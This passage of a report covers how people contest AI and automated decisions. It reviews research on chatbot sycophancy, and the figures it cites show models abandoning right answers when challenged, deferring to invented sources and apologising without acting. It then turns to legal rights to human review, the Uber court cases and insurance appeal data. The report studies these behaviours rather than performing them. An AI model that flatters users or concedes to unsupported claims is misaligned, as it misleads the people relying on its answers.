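These participants had seen the truth for themselves, so they resemble a user with contrary evidence more closely than the policy debaters' audience does. But a question containing the false detail misled them, rather than an argument. The model then agreed with people who accepted the detail, so the effect is partly due to flattery. The experiment had no human interviewer, so it can't show that a language model is worse than a police officer who asks the same leading questions.

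The closest follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), came from an overlapping team, so it is not an independent replication. In it, 180 people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A summary with false details created some false memories, and a chatbot that introduced false details created more. This makes it less likely that the earlier result depended on something peculiar to the robbery video, although in both experiments the researchers set up the systems to mislead.

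### Users who check

Nearly every public account of a chatbot denying a recent fact comes from someone who didn't believe the chatbot. Karpathy kept presenting evidence until he found that the model wasn't connected to search. Gurko threatened to check Claude and Google, and trusted ChatGPT less afterwards. The user who clicked on Gemini's links found that they were dead. People who accepted a wrong answer may never have learned that it was wrong, and so would have had nothing to post about. We therefore can't use these accounts to estimate how many users resist.

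Many participants in the experiments also resisted persuasion. Among Hackenburg's participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so just over half did not. Between 24% and 34% switched after talking to human persuaders. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

Researchers know less about what people do between doubting an answer and accepting it. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. They found that most studies measure only reliance, so when a user accepts a wrong answer, researchers often can't tell whether the user trusted it, tried to check it and failed, or gave up. They also found that people rely less on wrong answers that contain noticeable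 inconsistencies or come with sources, which make an answer easier to check if they are real.

Gurko noticed that at some point he had stopped verifying anything and was only trying to win the argument with the model. Arguing with a model is a poor way to check a public fact such as who is mayor of New York. Opening a news site takes a minute, and the result doesn't depend on the model's output.

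Wired reminded its readers that chatbots' information is likely to be out of date. Columbia Journalism Review objects that this makes users responsible for a failure they can't foresee, since they aren't told when the product hasn't searched. The magazine argues that a product advertised as having live search is defective if it fails to search when asked a plain question about the news. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view of responsibility in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Blanchard and colleagues discuss. It held the airline responsible for misleading information its chatbot had given a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

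## When a language model backs down

The blogger who argued with ChatGPT about Maduro's capture eventually got it to concede most of the point. Such a concession may settle very little, even if the user treats it as a win. Many language models tend to agree with the user whatever the evidence, a habit called sycophancy, so they also concede to people who are wrong. A chatbot may also have no power to change the bill, claim or record in dispute.

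### What a concession is worth

A model's concession is evidence that its first answer was wrong only if the model concedes more often when wrong than when right. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) measured both rates in small open models. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU, which covers many exam subjects, or ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. After every answer, right or wrong, Lee replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Lee then let the model respond at length and recorded its final choice.

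Alibaba's Qwen3-8B got 705 of 1,000 MMLU questions right at first. After the challenge, it abandoned 12.6% of its right answers (about 89) and corrected 43.1% of its wrong ones (about 127). So 59% of these changes were corrections. (Lee does not count switches from one wrong answer to another.) A changed answer was therefore some evidence that the first answer was wrong, since only 29.5% of all first answers were wrong. But anyone who adopted the new answer each time would have been wrong about two times in five.

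| Model and questions | First answers wrong | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Share of these changes that were corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, science | 14.1% | 49.6% | 3.6% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 34.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 29.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | 59% |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 41.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | 54% |
| OLMo-2-7B, science | 23.4% | 36.8% | 12.8% | 47% |

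A concession can be worth less from a more accurate model, because that model has more right answers to abandon. Suppose a model was right 95% of the time and had Qwen3-8B's rates. Out of 1,000 answers, it would abandon about 120 right ones and correct about 22 wrong ones, so only 15% of these changes would be corrections. Lee gives a general rule for when challenging every answer helps:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × correction rate) − (share right × abandonment rate)

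For Qwen3-8B this gives a gain of 3.8 percentage points. For the imaginary model, it gives a loss of nearly 10.

Lee's challenge contained no evidence, whereas a user with a payslip gives the model something to assess. The model's concession should therefore be more accurate, but it is based on the payslip and so isn't separate evidence that the user is right.

A model's "You're right" can mean even less than a changed answer. Lee reports that OLMo-2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, opened 80% of its replies on MMLU with a concession but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. It often apologized and then repeated its answer.

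### Why tests of sycophancy disagree

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in several AI assistants. They linked it to training on human preferences, since people tend to rate responses that agree with them more highly. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes their work and other early studies, in which challenges such as "Are you sure?" made chat models drop a right answer on 10% to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. Suggesting a specific alternative usually changed more answers than expressing doubt, and repeating the objection over many turns overturned more answers.

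These studies mostly counted how often models abandoned right answers. An experiment cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) counted every change, and found that just asking "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers across ten models. Neither figure is enough to tell how strongly a concession suggests that the first answer was wrong. That requires knowing separately how often models change right answers and how often they change wrong ones.

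SycEval, a benchmark from 2025, does separate them. It challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with up to four layers of rebuttal: a contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. But its overall sycophancy rate includes changes from wrong to right, as *FIGS* (2026) points out. A model that corrected none of its mistakes would therefore score better than one that corrected them all.

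The length of the reply also affects how often a model changes its answer. When Lee limited Qwen3-4B to 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it corrected 12.3% of its wrong MMLU answers, compared with 43.2% when it had up to 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned changed much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%. OLMo-2 abandoned about a fifth of its right answers when it could write a full reply, but never changed its answer when it had to give one immediately. Testing it only with immediate answers would have made it look perfectly firm.

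*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result than Lee's. Empty challenges turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones. A user of such a model is better off ignoring the answer it gives after an empty challenge. Because the two findings conflict, there is good reason not to assume that any particular chatbot corrects itself when challenged.

### Models that follow whoever seems credible

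In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested four much stronger models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right, and varied who made the claim.

The models followed apparently credible sources, such as experts or reference works, far more often than they followed the user's opinion, and they followed a source more often when its stated record was better. A wrong answer was especially influential when it came from a lookup tool the model had called, but in most models it had nearly as much effect when the user only said the tool had returned it. A user who invents a lookup result may therefore persuade a model almost as easily as one who has a real result.

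The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see their answer. The user's false claim influenced the models about as much as before, which is evidence against the idea that models give way mainly to please the user. Shapira and colleagues argue instead that models revise their answers in response to information generally, which is useful, but give too much weight to unsupported claims from the user.

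If so, a model that backs down less often may just be less responsive to everything. In another comparison, the model's first answer was wrong on half of the questions, and on those the suggested answer was correct. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it was also much less likely to accept a well-supported correction. If Sonnet 5 concedes to a user and Opus 5 does not, the difference may reflect how readily each model changes its answer more than whether the user is right.

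### Clinging to an answer and overreacting to criticism

The same model can hold to an answer too firmly and also give one up too easily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it advice from an invented adviser, described as another model. The adviser agreed with Gemma's answer, disagreed with it, or had its own answer hidden. The researchers also told Gemma how accurate the adviser was, from 50% to 100%. Gemma could see its own first answer in some trials but not in others.

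Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Seeing the earlier answer made the model more confident, even though it gave the model no new information about the city. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time with its answer visible and 85% of the time with it hidden.

The researchers also compared the changes in Gemma's confidence with those that Bayes' rule would require. Opposing advice changed its confidence 2 to 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it by roughly the right amount. The overreaction is clearest when the researchers described the adviser as 50% accurate. With two options, such advice is no better than a coin toss and should have changed nothing. But when Gemma couldn't see its initial answer, it switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence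 was above about 77%.

GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. These are older models, and the criticism was presented as coming from a second model rather than a user, so the numbers may not apply to current chatbots. But in an ordinary conversation the model's first answer is always visible, which may help explain why a chatbot can resist several good objections and then abandon its position.

Asking the question again in a new conversation, without mentioning the earlier answer or the objection, avoids both problems. Gemma's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when the prompt contained neither its first answer nor any advice. Asking again can reveal an unstable answer, but getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that it is right, since *Not One Belief* found that asking again did not correct wrong answers either.

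### Training models not to give way

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that it described as "overly flattering or agreeable" in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Training models to resist users may reduce this behavior, but it can also make them reject valid corrections.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions that older open models had answered wrongly. A simulated user suggested the correct answer but added "I am not sure". Models trained on examples of a model resisting its user accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own method, which teaches them to reason about how uncertain they are, accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

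The low figures show that the training had a drawback, but rejecting a hesitant suggestion that comes with no evidence can sometimes be reasonable. The user was right in every one of these cases, but the model could not know that. Shapira and colleagues propose judging a change of answer by the evidence available at the time, which is a better standard. By that standard, it is more worrying when a model rejects a reliable source.

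When researchers tried to reduce sycophancy in existing models by instructing them not to defer to the user, the models also became less likely to follow credible sources. In two small open models, the researchers then switched off 1,000 of the billions of weights, chosen because they supported sycophancy. The models kept almost all their general abilities but became less responsive to credible sources, including when the source was right.

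Lee found the same trade-off. An adjustment to Qwen3-4B's internal activity stopped it from abandoning any right answers, but cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. In that experiment, the model had to answer without reasoning first. Lee found that the two behaviours no longer changed together when models could reason first, so the trade-off may not be inevitable. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tries to separate them by reducing the influence of the parts of a message that only apply pressure and increasing the influence of those that contain information.

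### An apology that changes nothing

Even a justified concession may have no effect outside the conversation. Suppose an electricity company bills a customer for a meter reading of 58,120, and she sends its chatbot a photograph that shows 51,820. The chatbot replies that she is right and apologizes. If it can read her account but not change it, the company will still take the billed amount from her bank account.

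The apology may even leave the customer worse off than a refusal would. If the chatbot had refused her, she would probably have complained to someone else, but after an apology she may think the matter is closed and miss any deadline for disputing the bill.

The chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* gave a customer wrong information rather than an apology, but the case also shows that a company may not be prepared to do what its chatbot writes. A tribunal can later hold the company responsible, but that doesn't help a customer know at the time whether the chatbot's reply has changed anything.

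### What OpenAI and Anthropic want a challenged model to do

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. The version that applied to GPT-4o, quoted by Fortune, said the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version dropped most of the detailed advice on style but kept the requirement to treat questions objectively. A user may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because the user seems to want to hear it.

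CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version also requires models to be open about what they do and do not know. Such openness would have helped in the argument about Maduro.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". It treats giving a deliberately vague answer to placate someone as a breach of honesty. It also asks Claude to treat documents that a user shares as information and judge how reliable they are. Under these rules, Claude should not concede just to end an argument or dismiss a pasted article without a good reason.

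Under the constitution, a company that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude does, but by default Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look for help elsewhere. A chatbot that followed this rule would tell the customer that it could not amend her electricity bill.

Neither company claims that its models fully follow these documents. Presumably the same constitution applies to both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, yet one followed users' suggestions nearly four times as often as the other. General principles also can't settle every case. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. A plausible document that the model can't verify is one such case.

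### What a useful reply contains

A useful reply explains what the user's evidence changes. For the electricity customer, the chatbot could say that the photograph shows 6,300 units less than the bill, so if it is a recent picture of her meter, the company has overcharged her. She can check that reasoning, which she can't do with "You're right". If the photograph had shown 58,120, the chatbot should tell her plainly that it supports the bill. Models often fail to disagree this plainly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that in five languages, models responded ambiguously to false claims and hid their disagreement behind affirming phrases. It also found that how models phrased a correction was related to how well it changed people's minds.

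The reply should also identify evidence that could settle the matter in either side's favour, unlike the tests that ChatGPT set the blogger. The electricity chatbot could ask for a photograph that shows the meter's serial number as well as the reading. If the number matches her account, the bill is wrong, and if it doesn't, she may have photographed her neighbour's meter. For a public fact such as who is president, the model can search or, if it has no search, say so and suggest a news site.

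Finally, the customer needs to know who can act on the evidence. The chatbot should tell her that only the billing team can replace the reading, how to reach them, and whether Friday's payment will go ahead in the meantime. It should give her a reference number if it has forwarded her photograph, and otherwise should not imply that someone is investigating.

A company could test for all this before releasing a chatbot to customers. It could send the same complaint many times, sometimes with a photograph that contradicts the bill and sometimes with one that confirms it, and count how often the chatbot concedes in each case. It could then check how many of the accounts had changed.

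## The right to a human review and what appeals achieve

If a company's chatbot can't correct a customer's bill, she needs to reach a person who can. Several laws now give people a right to have a person review more serious decisions, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker. The laws cover different decisions, and none guarantees that the reviewer will correct a wrong result.

### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

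The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. An organization may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law allows it and protects the person's interests. Under the first two exceptions, the organization must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

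Most of the decisions in this report involved a human at some stage. A Polish job-centre counsellor formally made the decision even when they kept the software's profile after a five-minute interview, so Article 22 would protect the unemployed person only if the counsellor's part didn't count as human involvement. Guidance from EU data protection authorities requires involvement that is more than symbolic, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision (summarized in Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*). Article 22 itself sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't mention new evidence.

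Responsibility is harder to assign when one company produces the output and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA would not tell the applicant how it had weighted the information, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the court's first interpretation of Article 22.

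Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the ruling puts the Article 22 duties on the credit agency, not just the lender. Otherwise, OQ might have had nobody to question, because the lender's staff couldn't explain a score they hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA could have replied that it hadn't refused anyone a loan.

The court didn't say what percentage would count as "strongly", but the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. That pattern is good evidence that the score determines who gets a loan, which was the legal question, though it doesn't prove that a lender's staff are missing errors.

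In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered what the person can find out. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the assessor had used her data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested the assessor could tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the assessor claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

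Such an explanation helps someone with contrary evidence decide what to send. If a higher recorded income would have changed the result, a customer whose income is wrong in the file knows to look for her payslips. The explanation helps less if the file is accurate and the method is at fault, because she can't tell from it whether the result should change.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, also covers systems that only advise a human. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that human overseers can disregard or reverse an output. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on outputs.

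Awareness helps only modestly, since Skitka's students still followed many wrong instructions after she had explained automation errors to them. The article also concerns what a system's design allows reviewers to do, so a system could comply even if its reviewers rarely catch a wrong output.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organization using one may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt the police where lawmakers consider this requirement disproportionate. A second check might not have helped Killinger in Reno, because another officer comparing the same photographs might well have agreed with the first. A second check is more useful if it relies on something other than the face, such as height.

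Metikoš complained in 2023 that the AI Act, as first proposed, gave affected people no right to an explanation. The final version added one in Article 86. People can ask an organization what role a system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies to decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human made the decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may miss. But Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed.

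The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same high-risk category, so it may have little effect until the duties apply.

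### Britain, Minnesota and California

Britain now allows more automated decisions and relies on safeguards afterwards. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organizations can now make most significant decisions by machine without the old exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

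The act treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, had already described what it expects from reviewers in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023). Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation against other information, and they need the authority and competence to go against it. Routinely applying the system's recommendations does not count as meaningful involvement.

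Minnesota's privacy act, in force since July 2025, lets consumers question an automated profile that contributed to an important decision about them. They can learn the reason for the result and see the data behind it. If the data is wrong, they can have it corrected and the decision reconsidered. That would help someone with a wrong wage record, but it would have done little against Australia's robodebt scheme, where the annual income figure could be accurate and the error came from averaging it.

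Since January 2025, health insurers in California may not let software deny care as medically unnecessary. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own circumstances, so a doctor who signed a batch of rejections without opening the files would not comply. From January 2027, a broader California rule requires businesses that automate important decisions to generally let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. This broader rule does not apply if a person involved in the decision can interpret the output, considers it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

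These definitions of human involvement are similar, and with all of them it is hard for an outsider to check whether reviewers considered all the evidence. An organization can easily write a procedure telling them to, but the procedure doesn't show that they did.

### How a Dutch court assessed Uber's reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this difficulty in April 2023, when it ruled in three linked cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had accused four drivers of fraud and permanently closed their accounts, which ended their work for the company.

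According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the court that software first looked for signs of fraud, and then two members of its risk team made these decisions. Internal protocols required the staff to analyse facts beyond the software's information before confirming or ruling out fraud. A lower court had accepted that this was human review.

The appeal court disagreed for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023, and other accounts). Uber had not explained how the staff influenced the decisions, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them respond. The court added that Uber had not made clear the qualifications and knowledge of the staff, who worked in Kraków (quoted in TaxiPoint, *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling brought to Amsterdam*).

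The court also looked at how Uber treated other drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a first warning and temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. It was sensible to look for such cases, because reviewers who never hear from the driver can assess only what the company already has, and a driver with an innocent explanation for a strange route has no chance to give it.

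The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court thought it made genuine human involvement sufficiently plausible.

An interview shows that a human took part, but not that they gave the driver's answers any weight. Officer Jager talked to Killinger, inspected his licence, phoned a supervisor and had the power to release him. His involvement was plainly more than symbolic, but he made the wrong decision. The Amsterdam test can therefore identify a review in which nobody considered the other side, but it doesn't measure a reviewer's sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

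Because the decision about the fourth driver passed the test, he also had weaker rights. The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision covers only solely automated decisions, so it rejected his request for that information. Metikoš criticizes this reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a human formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that holds a brief interview may be able to keep its reasons for suspicion secret, so the driver enters the interview without knowing what to rebut.

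The other three drivers were entitled to an explanation. Uber and Ola argued that giving one would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. The court accepted that they could protect some details, but found that withholding everything was neither proportionate nor necessary. According to Metikoš, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and their relative weight at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Ola also had to give drivers meaningful information about its use of "fraud probability scores".

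### What the drivers' victory achieved

The court ruled in April 2023 on accounts that Uber said it had closed between 2018 and 2020. In October 2023, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), another Amsterdam court found that Uber had not complied with the order and told it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. Drivers who had won in court were thus still trying to obtain the explanation several years after losing their work.

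A complaint to a regulator took even longer to resolve. In 2020, the French human rights association La Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly about automated account closures. The Dutch data protection authority handled the complaint because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority has now fined Uber €824,990,000. The authority found that no human intervened when Uber temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings.

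Uber disputes this, saying in a Reuters report carried by Euronext that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent removal. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure doesn't include temporary suspensions, during which a driver can't earn through the app.

A fine this large gives other companies a strong reason to add human reviewers, but less reason to make the reviews good. The authority penalized Uber for having no human involvement, and a company can fix that by hiring reviewers who agree with every automated decision.

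### Four million denials

There are much better figures on what happens when people appeal a decision in health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover older and disabled Americans under the public Medicare programme. Nearly all of them require prior authorization for some services, which means the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organization KFF, uses data that insurers must report to the government.

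Insurers denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, counting those they approved only in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed. To find the share of all denials that insurers reversed, multiply the two rates:

0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093, or 9.3%

This works out at about 380,000 reversals. Insurers upheld about 90,000 other denials, and nobody appealed the remaining 3.6 million, or 88.5% of the total.

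The table gives the share of all denials that insurers would have reversed if everyone had appealed, under different assumptions about the 88.5% that weren't appealed. The appeal figures don't show that about 80% of all denials were wrong, or that only 9.3% were.

| Share of unappealed denials that insurers would have reversed | Resulting share of all denials |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 20% | 27% |
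| 50% | 54% |
| 80.7%, as among actual appeals | 80.7% |
| All | 97.8% |

The data show only that the figure is between 9.3% and 97.8%. To narrow that range, someone would have to take a random sample of the denials that patients didn't appeal and decide them as if they had been appealed.

### Which denials people appeal

Appealed denials are unlikely to be typical. Doctors have limited time and will probably appeal for patients with strong cases, which would make the 80.7% too high an estimate for the other denials. But patients who are very ill or find the process confusing may not appeal even when their case is excellent, so some of the strongest cases may never be appealed.

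The differences between insurers don't settle which effect is larger. If people appealed only their strongest cases, insurers with the lowest appeal rates should tend to reverse the largest share of appealed denials. Kaiser Foundation Health Plan had the lowest appeal rate among the large insurers, at 1.6% of denials, but it also reversed the smallest share of those appealed, 51.0%. Centene reversed the largest share, 95.5%. Kaiser's denials may differ from other insurers', though, because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors.

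Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorization for far fewer services. In 2022, people appealed 6.4% of its denials and won 28.7% of those appeals. For medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of the appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. These two categories fit the idea that appeals are stronger when people appeal a smaller share of denials. Hospital outpatient services don't fit it, because people appealed only 6.6% of those denials but won just 22.2% of the appeals. The rules for each service also differ, and three categories are too few to separate the explanations.

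### Why a reversal may not mean an error

KFF points out that a high reversal rate could mean either that insurers should have approved the requests the first time or that the original requests lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. Suppose a doctor requests a scan but forgets to attach the test result that shows the patient needs it. The insurer denies the request, the doctor appeals with the result, and the insurer approves it. The denial may have been correct given the evidence the insurer had, but the patient still waited longer for a scan she needed.

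A reviewer who has the test result and follows the software anyway is deferring to a machine despite contrary evidence. Failing to request the missing document is a different fault, one of system design, but both count the same way in the reversal rate.

An insurer's incentives may also affect how often it reverses denials. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a suggestion from the health department's inspector general that this may encourage insurers to examine appeals closely. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed plans under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, and 43% in the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces.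 The other two markets have no automatic outside review, but they also cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison supports the inspector general's explanation without establishing it.

The 67% for 2025 covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so it doesn't show that reversals have become rarer since 2024. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can repeat the 9.3% calculation for 2025 from these figures.

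Neither dataset shows how often software was responsible. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but they don't have to report which denials it contributed to, and people made many of these decisions. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using technology such as AI. Without those reports, the 80.7% is evidence about appeals against an institution's decisions in general, and can't show how often an algorithm was wrong or staff wrongly accepted its output.

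According to the figures, a second review changed the outcome for hundreds of thousands of patients, and most people who appealed got at least part of what they asked for.

### Why people don't appeal

Few people appeal, even though more than 80% of appeals succeed. Some of the 88.5% who didn't appeal presumably agreed with the denial, chose another treatment or sent in a new request with better documents. Others may not have known what to do. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a second-hand source from a vendor, cites an earlier KFF survey in which many people were confused by their coverage and didn't know how to file an appeal. In other KFF research, a quarter of insured adults struggled to understand specific terms their insurer used.

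Someone who knows how to appeal may still decide not to because she expects to lose. Suppose a treatment is worth $400 to a patient, and she would pay $100 to avoid the phone calls and forms. Appealing is worthwhile if she has more than a 25% chance of winning. If she thinks her chance is 10%, she will reasonably give up, even if her actual chance is 60%. Publishing reversal rates could correct her pessimism, but the 80.7% reversal rate describes people who chose to appeal, so it may overstate her own chance.

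Cost and poor notice can also keep people from contesting a decision, as robodebt and Michigan's fraud findings showed, so a low appeal rate is weak evidence that people accept the decisions. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, but that rise alone doesn't show that the denials became less accurate.

### The same answer from Gmail

An appeal can also be easy to file but almost impossible to argue. In a 2025 *Financial Times* column reprinted by The Irish Times, a journalist describes losing access to the Gmail account she used for correspondence about a book. Google told her that the account appeared to have sent unwanted content, that "automatic processing" had produced the decision, and that she could appeal.

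She hadn't sent any spam and didn't know why the system had flagged her. In the appeal box, she could only write that she hadn't done it and needed her email. Two days later, Google replied that it had reviewed her appeal and the restriction would remain. The reply gave no reasons and didn't identify the supposed spam, but it invited her to appeal again. She appealed several more times without success, then gave up.

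Her bare denial, like the casino visitor's, was weak evidence, and Google had no more reason to believe her fifth denial than her first. To offer anything stronger, she needed to know what had triggered the restriction. If it was a batch of similar emails to people she was interviewing for the book, she could have explained them. If someone else had used her account, she could have shown where she was at the time. When users aren't told the reasons for a restriction, an innocent person and a spammer will send much the same appeal, and even a careful reviewer will struggle to tell them apart.

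The journalist sympathized somewhat with Google. It has too many customers to detect abuse without automation, and the more it reveals about its methods, the easier they are to evade. Uber and Ola made the same argument in Amsterdam, and the court's answer suggests a compromise. Google could have told her which day's messages had caused the problem without revealing how its system recognizes spam.

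She also asked Ben Green, who studies human oversight of government algorithms, about the right to a human review. He said that reviewers often have many cases and little time, and that many outputs are statistical predictions, which people who are bad at making them may be no better at evaluating. The second point is a serious objection when a reviewer has to judge whether a borrower will repay a loan in three years. It is weaker for an accusation about the past, because Google has a record of whether an account sent thousands of identical messages last Tuesday.

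When she decided to write about the experience, she emailed Google's press office with the details. Her access was back by the end of the day. Google declined to comment on the record, so it isn't known whether anyone there had found a mistake or wanted to avoid bad publicity. It also isn't known whether a human had read any of her appeals. She told the press office much the same thing she had told the appeals system, but she was also writing a newspaper column about it, which most people whose appeals fail can't do.

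## Changing what the reviewer sees

A person who reads an appeal still has to work out whether the output was wrong. Designers have tried to make this easier by changing what the reviewer's screen shows, or in what order. Many of these changes affect how often people override a system, but they help only if they add more right overrides than wrong ones, or prevent more wrong overrides than right ones.

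### Separating better judgement from more agreement

In signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, a reviewer has some amount of doubt about each output and overrides it when the doubt passes a threshold. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some right outputs cause more doubt than some wrong ones. A new screen can increase the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. Or it can move only the threshold, so that the reviewer overrides both right and wrong outputs more often, or both less often.

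The calculation compares how often people override wrong outputs with how often they override right ones:

sensitivity = z(share of wrong outputs overridden) − z(share of right outputs overridden)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A reviewer who overrides 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones therefore has a sensitivity of about 2. A reviewer who overrides 30% of both, or 90% of both, has a sensitivity of 0 because they can't tell wrong outputs from right ones.

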